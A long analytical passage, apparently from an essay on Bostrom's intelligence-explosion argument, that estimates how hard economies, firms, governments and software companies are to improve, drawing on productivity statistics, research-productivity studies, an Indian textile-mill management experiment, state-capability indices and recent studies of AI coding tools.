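Even the figures for output per worker may overstate growth for humanity as a whole. According to The Conference Board, world output grew by 3.2% in 2024 and employment by 1.5%, which implies growth of 1.7% in output per worker, but its tables give 2.3%. The higher figure is probably an average of individual countries' growth rates that gives rich countries more weight. Employment tends to grow fastest in poor countries, where each worker produces less, and this lowers the world's average output per worker. If we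 treat humanity as one system, 1.7% is arguably the better number, and it makes k about 59 years.

Figures for a single year are unreliable. World output per worker fell by 1% in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, while output per hour rose by 3.3%. Many people kept their jobs but worked fewer hours, so the two figures can't both measure a change in humanity's capability. Sources also disagree about the same year. For Japan in 2024, The Conference Board estimates that output per hour rose by 0.6%, while the OECD estimates that it fell by 1.3%.

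### Catching up and moving ahead

The world average combines countries that are developing new methods with others that are adopting existing ones. China's output per worker grew by 9.8% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 7.5% a year from 2011 to 2019, but in 2024 it was still 29% of the American level. In the United States, where output per worker is among the highest in the world, it grew by 0.9% a year from 2011 to 2019, which corresponds to a k of about 111 years.

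The relevant rate depends on the comparison. Catching up adds to what humanity can do, so it belongs in an estimate of total capacity. But a machine moving from human level to superintelligence would eventually have nothing left to copy from people, and from then on growth in the leading economies is a closer parallel than growth in China.

Not every country improves. Isaksson found that output per worker in Angola, adjusted for prices, fell from $14,134 in 1960 to $3,050 in 2000. In 2000, many poor countries still produced less from a given amount of capital per worker than the best performers did in 1960.

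American output per hour rose 2.2% in 2024, more than double the average rate of the 2010s, which raises the question of whether AI is already making economies easier to improve. The OECD calls such figures "early, tentative signals" of an effect from AI. But Hiring Lab reports that American TFP growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, and attributes more of that year's growth in labour productivity to capital spending, including spending on AI. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) adds that official data may undercount hours by leaving out unauthorised immigrants who are still working, which would overstate productivity.

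Most economists who forecast AI's effect on the whole economy expect it to be modest. The OECD cites one estimate that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over ten years, and others of 0.2 to 1.3 points for the G7 group of large rich economies. Adding 1.3 points to America's 1.7% would bring k down to about 33 years. These forecasts are based on what AI can do for particular tasks and how quickly firms adopt it, so they could be far too low if AI becomes able to do most work.

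### What productivity leaves out

Productivity is only a proxy for collective capacity. Statisticians count goods and services largely by what people pay for them, but much of what a society can do has no price. Leaving something out biases the growth rate only if the missing part grows faster or slower than the rest. Suppose a society's measured output is 100 and grows by 2% a year, and it also has free services worth 10 that grow by 10% a year. The total grows by 3 on a base of 110, or about 2.7%, so the official figure is about 0.7 percentage points too low.

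The same arithmetic limits how much such corrections can raise the estimate. For true growth to reach 10% a year while measured growth stayed at 2%, the missing part would have to be very large or grow very fast. If statisticians were missing half of society's capacity, for example, that half would have to grow by 18% a year.

Free digital services probably contribute to underestimation. To value AI services that cost users little or nothing, economists have asked people how much money they would accept to give them up. The OECD describes one such experiment, in which the estimated benefits to Americans rose substantially between July 2025 and March 2026. These answers measure how much people value a service, which may differ from how much more they can accomplish with it.

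Investment in organisations is also hard to measure. When a firm retrains its staff or redesigns its procedures, its accounts record the cost but often miss the lasting asset. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall while firms adapt to a new technology, and rise only when the benefits arrive. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Because measured growth is too low at first and too high later, long-run averages are less distorted than short-run ones. New international accounting standards should capture more of this investment, but the OECD does not expect comparable data for a broad set of countries before the early 2030s.

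Natural resources and pollution can bias the estimate upwards. Oil-rich Venezuela ranked seventh in the world for output per worker in 1960 and 45th in 2000, although its people's abilities had hardly declined that much. Standard productivity figures also ignore damage from emissions, so they overstate progress when the damage grows faster than output and understate it when a country cleans up its industry without producing less.

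These statistics measure science even less well. National accounts generally value unsold research at its cost, so a mathematical proof that anyone may use adds little more than the mathematician's salary until somebody builds on it. Productivity growth therefore understates the growth of capacity when discoveries are made faster than they are put to use. It can also overstate that growth, because firms may keep exploiting old discoveries for decades after new ones have become rarer.

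A rise in IQ scores can't be converted into a percentage improvement in capacity, because the scores rank people against one another on a scale without a true zero. Average scores in most populations rose by about three points a decade for some sixty years, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but Bostrom notes (page 273) that the rise seems to have stopped or reversed in Britain, Denmark and Norway. Researchers also disagree about how much of the rise was a real gain in intelligence.

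The quality of collective decisions is probably the most serious omission. Statisticians commonly value government services at cost, so a ministry that starts to choose better policies with the same staff and budget appears no more productive. The benefit enters the figures only if the rest of the economy produces more, and the wars and epidemics that good decisions prevent do not appear in them. Productivity growth therefore understates the growth of collective capacity if institutions are getting better at making decisions, but overstates it if they are getting worse, since a society could double its output per worker while becoming more likely to blunder into a nuclear war.

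## How much effort does that growth take?

Growth of 2% a year would indicate low recalcitrance if a few hundred people produced it and high recalcitrance if it took a hundred million. Bostrom calls the effort behind humanity's progress vast but doesn't quantify it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research, the part of that effort that is easiest to count. They found that research effort has multiplied almost everywhere they looked, while the growth it produces has mostly held steady or slowed. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion.

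### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing a system's yearly percentage growth by the number of researchers working to improve it. Suppose 1,000 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2% a year and it now takes 4,000 to do the same. Research productivity would have fallen to a quarter of its old level, and recalcitrance would have quadrupled if we measure improvement in percentages.

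Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of graduates that the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. Unlike a simple headcount, this measure includes laboratory equipment and reflects differences in talent, since less talented people usually earn less and so add less to the total. That brings it close to Bostrom's quality-weighted effort. Correcting only for inflation would have exaggerated the rise in effort, because graduates' pay tends to grow faster than prices and an unchanged team would have seemed to get bigger every year.

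For the American economy, the economists measured spending as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. For computer chips, they used the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, with patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. For new drugs, they used the research budgets of pharmaceutical companies. Spending is hard to separate by disease, so for cancer and heart disease they counted scientific publications or clinical trials instead.

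The table shows Bloom and colleagues' main results. In Jones's equation, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1), so r, the returns to research effort, is 1/β. They give no β for medicine, where they measured output in new drugs or years of life instead of percentage growth.

| What researchers were improving | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
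|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None (a 1.7-fold rise) | −0.9 | – |
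| Number of new drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – | – |
| Cancer survival (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | – | – |
| Heart disease deaths (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – | – |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The crop figures include research on pesticides and herbicides. If we count only research on seeds, effort on corn rose 23-fold and the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. On this measure, cotton is no longer an exception.

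Research productivity can rise before it falls. In cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s, when each clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 this had fallen to just over one year. Bostrom expects a similar pattern for drugs that enhance thinking.

The firms in the table are the study's closest test of how hard organisations are to improve, but they are also its weakest evidence. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research. Young firms also tend to grow fast and slow down as they mature, so research productivity within a surviving firm would probably fall even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. Bloom and colleagues left out firms whose sales shrank, but when they put many of these back, they still found that research productivity fell by about 9% to 10% a year.

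### Two values of r

Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, so it doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is 4.17 doublings. Hence

**r = 21.5 ÷ 4.17 ≈ 5.2**

Bloom and colleagues reach nearly the same figure from growth rates. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β is 7/35 = 0.2 and r is 5.

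In the American economy, effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.5%. If both rates had been steady, r would be 1.5/4.3, or 0.35. However, TFP growth fell by nearly half over the period, so effort was rising while its results were shrinking. We can allow for this by calculating β from the fall in research productivity, which averaged 5.1% a year:

**β = 5.1 ÷ 1.5 = 3.4, and so r = 1 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 0.29**

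This matches the β that Bloom and colleagues report. Erdil and colleagues warn that such simple estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. A threefold error in the less favourable direction would put chips at 1.7 and the economy at 0.9, still on opposite sides of 1, but a larger error could put them on the same side.

Chips have the higher r, even though their research productivity fell faster (6.8% a year, against 5.1% for TFP), because chips improved so much more. Chip density doubled every two years, and each doubling reduced research productivity by only 13%. TFP takes 46 years to double at 1.5% a year, and research productivity falls by about 90% in that time. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chipmakers kept increasing their research because so many industries wanted better chips.

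The cutoff of 1 applies only if a system's contribution to research rises in proportion to the measure of its improvement. People did most of the research on chips, so an r of 5 does not mean that chips were close to an intelligence explosion. Even if computers had done all of it, a chip with twice as many transistors might not have done twice as much research. If the research computers could do rose only as the fifth root of chip density, an r of 5 would be just enough for steady exponential growth.

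### How steady growth hides rising recalcitrance

Chip density doubled in two years in the early 1970s and in two years again four decades later, but the later doubling took 18 times as much research. The growth rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harder chips had become to improve. If research productivity had stayed constant, the extra effort would have made density grow 18 times as fast.

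We can also ask what would have happened if chipmakers had never increased their effort. With effort fixed and a starting growth rate of g, Jones's equation has the solution

**A^β = 1 + βgt**

where A is density as a multiple of its starting level. With β = 0.2, g = 0.35 and t = 43 years, A comes to about 1,000. Density would have risen a thousandfold by 2014 instead of the actual three-millionfold, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years. For the American economy, with β at 3.4 and growth starting at 1.5% a year, fixed effort would take nearly 190 years to double TFP. To keep growth constant instead, Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years.

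All of this measures improvement in percentages. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why that should be the benchmark for whether ideas are harder to find. Bloom and colleagues accept that their choice is a convention and that they could as well have asked in their title whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For chips, the answer reverses if we count the transistors added instead of the percentage increase, because the research needed for each extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. The American economy became more recalcitrant on either measure. Its TFP roughly trebled, so the effort needed for a fixed absolute gain rose about 14-fold, compared with 41-fold for a fixed percentage gain.

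Bostrom partly anticipated the point about chips in endnote 23, where he concedes that Moore's law looks slower once we allow for chipmakers' growing effort. His explosion still happens if we put the chip value of β, 0.2, into the equations of his Box 4 and keep the same speed at the crossover, but growth diverges after about 23 months instead of 18. With the American economy's value, 3.4, there is no explosion. The first doubling after the crossover takes 28 months and the next about 15 years.

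### Is research spending the right measure?

The figure for chips depends on which firms' research we count. Bloom and colleagues find that effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold for different groups of firms, and 347-fold for Intel alone. The blog Nintil suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. This would matter for recalcitrance because Bostrom weights effort by quality, so a badly run laboratory supplies less effort than its budget implies. But Intel's rise is so large mostly because the company started small, with 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. On all of these counts r is well above 1, ranging from about 2.5 for Intel alone to about 7 for the narrowest definition of chip research.

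Allowing for duplicated work barely changes r. If λ were ¾ instead of 1, the estimate of β would fall by about the same proportion, so the two changes would nearly cancel.

A more serious difficulty for the economy-wide figure is that the number of products keeps growing. If a country goes from ten products to a hundred, with 100 researchers on each, research effort rises tenfold, but each product may be as easy to improve as before. Several economists defended constant research productivity in this way in the late 1990s, which is why Bloom and colleagues studied individual crops, chips and diseases. They found that research productivity fell there too, which counts against this defence. They acknowledge that inventing new kinds of product might be as easy as ever if none of the additional researchers work on it, but they consider this unlikely.

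Better tools bias the estimate the other way. A researcher today has computers and databases that nobody had in the 1930s, but counts the same as a researcher from then. The figures therefore combine two trends, ideas getting harder to find and people getting better at finding them. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find*, a post on the Progress Forum, separates the two and infers that the second usually outweighs the first, because growth has accelerated over the long run. If we counted better tools as additional effort, as Bostrom's idea of optimisation power seems to allow, recalcitrance would have risen by more than the figures show.

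### Are ideas scarcer, or do they produce less growth?

Bloom and colleagues measure research and growth, but not the ideas that connect them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to study the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They find that American firms obtain more patents for a given amount of research than they used to, and that the link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its labour productivity has been fairly steady. The growth that patents do not account for has declined. The paper's 2025 version, which followed the patenting of all American firms over 46 years, also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

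One reply is that a patent is a legal claim, and firms may have learned to split the same discovery into more of them. The evidence on high-quality patents weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. Even if we accept the results, they conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest. The steady relationship is between the growth rates of patents and productivity. If productivity grows by a fixed percentage only when patents do too, steady growth requires more patents each year. It probably also requires ever more research, which is what Bloom and colleagues found.

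The cause still matters to anyone who wants to lower recalcitrance. *Asterisk's Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay, proposes that new ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, better marketing or more competition might do as much for growth as more laboratories. *EIG's AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from an American think tank, applies the argument to AI. A huge supply of artificial researchers could make up for low output per researcher if that is holding the economy back, but would help less if the obstacle lies elsewhere.

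Competition between firms is another possible explanation. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the extra output American manufacturers got from additional R&D rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. But they say rivals' research also became more effective, so each firm's innovations became obsolete sooner. More of a firm's research then goes into replacing innovations that competitors have overtaken, and less of it adds to productivity. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possibility, that established firms now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. In either case, the economy as a whole may become more recalcitrant even if individual laboratories are as good as ever.

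### Effort outside research

A society's optimisation power includes the work of scientists, managers who reorganise factories, officials who rewrite tax codes and teachers who revise curricula. R&D spending covers little of this work outside science. Research budgets are also a better guide to technology than to organisation, since an improved variety of wheat can raise yields even on a badly run farm.

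The effort that goes into management and reform is much harder to count. Managers improve a business and run it in the same working day, and accounts seldom separate the two. Any total for the effort behind humanity's growth would be a guess, and the estimate of recalcitrance depends heavily on it. If research takes 3% of a society's capacity and the society grows by 2% a year, its recalcitrance is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. If management and reform take another 12%, its recalcitrance is 0.15/0.02 = 7.5.

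The missing effort could also change r. If it grew as fast as research, r for the American economy would stay near 0.3. If it is much larger than research and grew only as fast as the number of workers, r would be higher. The world's workforce grew by 1.67% a year from 1960 to 2000. If American effort of all kinds grew at that rate, r would be TFP growth of 1.5% divided by 1.67%, or about 0.9. Better education would also have raised the quality of managers' work, so quality-weighted effort probably grew faster than this and r is probably lower.

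## Why are firms and governments hard to improve?

An experiment gives a more reliable estimate of an organisation's recalcitrance than its accounts do, because researchers know how much help each firm received and can compare it with similar firms that received less. The economist Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues ran such an experiment in textile mills near Mumbai. The results bear on Bostrom's claims that making organisations more efficient takes great effort and that they need constant reform "just to prevent deterioration" (page 67 of his book).

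### Five months of advice for Indian mills

For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) paid an international consulting firm to advise a random selection of mills in India. The experiment covered 17 family-owned firms, which wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. They were large by local standards, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. The factory floors were often dirty, nobody kept the stores of yarn and spare parts in order, and 19% of the workforce checked cloth and mended defects.

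The consultants first spent about 15 days in each plant over a month, measuring its performance and recommending changes. The six firms in the control group got little more than this diagnosis. The consultants stayed at the other 11 firms' plants for four more months, again for about 15 days a month, and helped managers carry out the recommendations. They concentrated on 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories. For example, managers learned to service machines regularly, record the cause of each breakdown, log defects by type and review the records daily.

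*Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports the results economists published in 2013. Within a year, productivity rose by 16.6% in the plants that received consulting. Output grew by 9.4%, and the number of quality defects fell by nearly half. The productivity measure is close to total factor productivity (TFP), which would take 19 years to rise by as much at its worldwide growth rate from 2000 to 2007.

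The advice was also cheap relative to the profit it generated. It cost the researchers about $75,000 per treated plant, partly because the consultants charged them half the usual rate. A firm would probably have paid about $250,000 for the same service. The published estimate of the extra profit is $325,000 per plant per year, so even at full price the advice would have paid for itself in about nine months. The 2011 draft estimated a productivity gain of only 11% and extra profit of about $230,000 a year, which would make the payback period 13 months.

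The study covered only seventeen firms, so Bloom and colleagues collected about 100 weeks of data from each plant and used statistical tests that remain valid for small samples. Because the control plants also received a diagnosis, the comparison may understate the effect of the full five months. The mills seem to have been typical of Indian manufacturing. On a survey scale from 1 (worst management practices) to 5 (best), they averaged 2.60, compared with 2.69 for Indian manufacturers in general and 3.33 for American ones.

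Bostrom's first claim therefore doesn't hold for a badly run mill. About 75 days of consultants' time, and some of the managers' own, greatly improved the mill, so its recalcitrance was low. It had improved slowly until then because hardly anyone was making the right kind of effort.

A whole industry is harder to improve than a single mill, however. The consultants phoned 66 eligible firms to offer free help, but only 34 were interested and 17 agreed to take part. Those that refused mostly said that they didn't need management advice or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week. If all 17 volunteers had received the full treatment and each had gained 16.6%, the average gain across the 66 firms would have been only about 4%, assuming that the firms were of similar size and that the others learned nothing. Anyone who wanted to raise the whole industry's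 productivity would have had to persuade owners as well as advise them.

### Why cheap improvements go unused

In a 2011 review, the economist Chad Syverson noted that researchers had found large and persistent gaps in productivity virtually everywhere they looked, even within narrowly defined industries. In American manufacturing, he found that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes, on average, nearly twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. The gap is about as wide for products that hardly vary from one maker to another, such as cement, white bread and blocks of ice.

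If the weaker plants could match the stronger ones, American industry would become much more productive without inventing anything. These figures probably overstate the possible gain, because some plants have better workers or machines in ways the data don't measure.

Management's share of the gap is hard to measure. Firms with better practices tend to be more productive, but profitable firms may also find it easier to adopt good practices. The Indian experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect. Its gain of 16.6% is 0.154 in logarithms, about a quarter of Syverson's gap of 0.651. This compares Indian mills with American plants, so it doesn't measure management's share in either country, but it suggests that five months of advice can close a substantial part of a typical gap.

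The mills' profits rose when they changed their practices in the experiment, which is evidence, at least for these mills, against the idea that poor-looking practices suit local conditions. Many economists used to hold that idea. They doubted that firms would leave such gains unused, because competition would drive badly run firms out of business. On that view, a mill that pays low wages might sensibly hire people to mend defects instead of preventing them.

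Ignorance seems to have been the main obstacle, though J-PAL describes the evidence for this as speculative. Many owners had never heard of daily factory meetings, standard operating procedures or limits on how much stock a mill should hold. They knew about simpler practices, such as counting defects, but didn't expect them to raise profits. Several firms said they didn't need better quality control because their quality was as good as other local firms'. When firms throughout a district are badly managed, they can't learn from one another that they could do much better. Their managers also had little reason to seek improvements, because Indian firms seldom tie pay or promotion to performance.

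Owners' wish to keep control was another obstacle. In every firm the managing director was the largest shareholder and all the directors belonged to the family. Owners who cannot tell what their managers are doing are reluctant to let them decide much. Once the mills collected better data, owners could monitor their plant managers more closely, and they let the managers make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and pay. Collecting better data therefore removed one of the obstacles to further change.

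Competition was too weak to make badly managed mills improve without consultants. In a competitive market, well-run firms expand and take customers from the others until these improve or close. According to Bloom and colleagues, new firms had difficulty entering the industry and existing ones had difficulty growing, so badly managed mills survived. An owner who has to supervise everything himself can run only so many plants, however good his methods are. The treated firms opened more plants than the control firms in the three years after the experiment began, which suggests that better management had eased this limit.

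### Do organisations deteriorate?

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the mills nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, or about 7% of the remaining practices each year if the rate was steady. They still used many more of the practices than the control plants, and a performance gap remained. Treated plants had 26.7% more looms per employee, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, but this figure is uncertain. They had more looms and fewer workers, and neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

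Bostrom blames deterioration on changing circumstances. At the mills, however, two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that the manager responsible had left and that the directors had no time for it. Such losses can happen even when nothing changes outside the firm. Some practices may have lapsed because they had become unnecessary, so counting dropped practices probably overstates the decline in the mills' performance.

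We can include deterioration in Bostrom's equation by subtracting a loss in proportion to the organisation's present level:

**dI/dt = O/R − δI**

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of an organisation's performance that would disappear each year without maintenance. Suppose that reform adds 9% a year to performance and that 7% is lost. An observer who divides the effort by the 2% net growth will overestimate R by a factor of 4.5. If reform adds only 7%, net growth is zero and the organisation appears impossible to improve. Deterioration can therefore make an organisation look highly recalcitrant even when each reform is easy to carry out.

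Aircraft manufacturing provides another test of whether organisations lose what they have learned. Since the 1930s, researchers have observed that each aircraft costs less to make as a manufacturer builds more of them, because its people get better at the work. If the organisation also forgets, then as time passes, past production should do less to lower costs, and costs should rise again after a period of low production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found evidence of both learning and forgetting in production records for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner.

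Other economists doubt that forgetting explains much. They studied strikes at the factories that built the TriStar and the MD-80, another airliner. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike but soon returned to their usual level, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*. This is good evidence that an organisation can survive a short interruption in its workers' practice. It is weaker evidence about the loss of managers, because supervisors and managers replaced the strikers on the production line and so kept their own knowledge fresh. In the Indian mills, the departure of managers led firms to abandon practices.

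The follow-up also shows that few practices spread between firms over the nine years, although many spread from treated plants to other plants that the same firm owned. These other plants ended up using about as many of the practices as the treated ones, so an owner who had seen the benefits could spread the practices within the firm without outside help. Seven years after the programme ended, treated firms were also more likely to be using consultants, and they had improved in areas that it had not covered, such as marketing. Some of them may have become easier to improve.

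### Countries that would need centuries

Evidence on governments is much less precise than evidence on firms, because researchers can't randomly assign better ministries to countries. They rely instead on indices of state capability, a government's ability to do what it has decided to do, such as police the streets or regulate firms.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) estimates how long weak states would take to catch up if they kept improving at their recent pace. Haiti and Liberia would need many decades to become as capable as India, itself only a moderately capable state, and thousands of years to match Singapore. A related paper, *The Mechanisms of Persistent Implementation Failure*, also covers Afghanistan and estimates that matching Singapore would take these countries hundreds of years, if not thousands.

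In later calculations, the three researchers found that 36 of 49 states with weak capability were getting weaker. Only three of the other 13 would become highly capable within 90 years at their current pace. For governments, then, Bostrom's second claim looks too mild, since most of these states deteriorated despite whatever reform there was.

The method divides the gap between two countries' scores by the weaker one's yearly gain, so small errors in that gain change the answer greatly. If a weak state scores 2 on a ten-point index and a highly capable one scores 6.5, the weak state will need 450 years to catch up at 0.01 points a year, but only 90 at 0.05. That 0.04-point difference is easily within the error of an index that depends on the judgement of experts and businesspeople, who may also rate a government higher when the economy is doing well. The records are also short. The widely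 used Worldwide Governance Indicators go back only to 1996.

Some indices also measure countries relative to one another. For many years, the world average in the Worldwide Governance Indicators was fixed at the same value, so a state that improved as fast as the rest of the world appeared to make no progress. The estimates of centuries and millennia are therefore best read as a vivid way of saying that recent progress has been close to zero, not as forecasts of when Liberia will catch up.

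Aid agencies and governments have worked on reform for decades, but progress has been slow. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) offer two explanations. They call the first "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments copy the outward form of successful institutions without their function. For example, a government might set up an anti-corruption agency that has an excellent legal mandate but never prosecutes anybody powerful. The agency satisfies donors and hides that nothing has changed, which lets both donors and the government avoid harder reforms.

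The other explanation is "premature load bearing", in which reformers ask a new system to do far more than it can. For example, a donor may expect a small and inexperienced tax office to follow the procedures of a rich country. The system fails under the strain, which discredits the reform and drives away its supporters. Local officials also lose the chance to work out something that suits them. Under these conditions, more pressure for quick results could make a government harder to improve.

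If this diagnosis is right, dividing the money spent on reform by the gain in capability overstates how recalcitrant governments are, because effort that goes into appearances should count for little when effort is weighted by quality. But the appearances persist because both donors and officials benefit from them, so reformers who want real change have to overcome those interests too.

### Fast reformers

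Singapore shows that extrapolating from a country's recent record can be misleading. Lee Kuan Yew and his colleagues took office in June 1959, and *Why Singapore works* credits them with bringing the country to First World status by 2000. The paper's explanation emphasises the ability of Singapore's ministers and the quality of its civil servants.

GovInsider's *Avoiding Asia's State Capacity Trap* reports Pritchett's finding that only eight of about a hundred developing states have built highly capable governments, among them Singapore, South Korea and Brunei. To qualify, a state needed institutions only about as good as Uruguay's. Among a hundred countries, we should expect a few to do very well even if nobody knows how to repeat their success. Singapore is also a single city, which may be easier to reform than a large country with many provinces.

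Economic growth doesn't reliably produce capable government. Since the 1990s, many Asian economies have grown rapidly while their governments' capability barely improved or declined. Productivity can rise by several percent a year even if public institutions don't improve, because firms can import machinery and adopt foreign methods without waiting for the state.

Like the Indian mills, Singapore was mostly catching up. Its leaders could study what worked in richer countries, and the mills' consultants taught practices that had long been routine elsewhere. Such cases are evidence of how hard it is to transfer a known method into an organisation, but much weaker evidence of how hard it is to improve one that is already among the best. The governance indices help little here, because a country near the top of a scale has little room to rise.

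### What AI tools do to software companies

Software companies that use AI to write code have no earlier adopter with decades of experience to copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their productivity within twelve months. He chose to measure this by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version.

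The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the announcement, each active developer averaged 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the average was 44.3, so the company reached its target in ten months. Very little changed at the time of the announcement. Developers produced about 12% more when they began to use AI, and their output kept rising as they gained experience with it.

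Some of the increase would probably have happened without AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold. This figure is uncertain because developers could choose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The researchers found no sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, and the typical pull request became larger. They consider their results an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, because the company set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

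The company's older programs were harder to improve. AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later but by only 12% in earlier ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. An old program contains years of past decisions that any new change has to fit with. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

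Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by reviewing less carefully or by having software do the reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting, and may not have properly checked them.

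So far the company seems to have avoided obvious harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they did not have to fix AI-written code unusually often in the two weeks after merging it. These are crude measures of quality, and they would not show whether the code was slowly becoming harder to understand.

Human review is also declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and found that reviewers were making fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI had written the code. Human reviewers were less likely to look at proposed code changes with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally, so a few very prolific contributors probably caused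 it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools ends up in finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that complete a task alone. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (small bundles of code changes) and contributed to 50% more projects, but issued only 30% more releases (finished versions for users).

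The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers didn't estimate how autonomous agents affected releases, because these agents cannot issue one directly. The 30% therefore comes from the other two kinds of tool, which raised commits by 140%. Even compared with 140%, most of the gain in commits did not carry through to releases.

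Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage of production combines what the previous stage supplies with further human work. What matters is how easily one can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, output cannot grow beyond a certain limit while human work stays the same, however much code the AI writes. The researchers estimate it at only 0.25. To see how restrictive this is, let X be the amount of code and H the human work at the next stage, and suppose that both are equally important at the start. Output is then

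**Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)**

When X and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. If a second stage of the same kind follows, that limit falls to 10%. The weights are arbitrary, but any others would give a similar result. Once code is plentiful, more effort on writing it achieves almost nothing, and the company will seem extremely recalcitrant until someone improves the later stages.

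The later stages can change. Demirer suggests that companies use smaller teams and move people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it. AI may also take over more of this work, as it did with much of the reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied. The limit in the formula applies only while H is fixed, so both studies may describe the early part of a J-curve, when firms are still adapting.

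Some of the bottlenecks lie outside the company. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. Either way, a software company could double its releases without becoming twice as useful to anyone.

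## If societies improve themselves, why do they grow so slowly?

Humans make every advance in humanity's tools, laws and organisations, so by Bostrom's definition humanity has always been past the crossover. Yet the world economy takes more than twenty years to double, while Bostrom thinks a machine past the crossover might double its intelligence in seconds.

A system that supplies all its own effort can grow exponentially and still grow slowly. Mathematically, its k could be a few seconds or, like the world economy's, about 30 years. Humanity's record therefore shows that self-improvement doesn't have to be fast, but we can't infer from it what k would be for a different kind of system.

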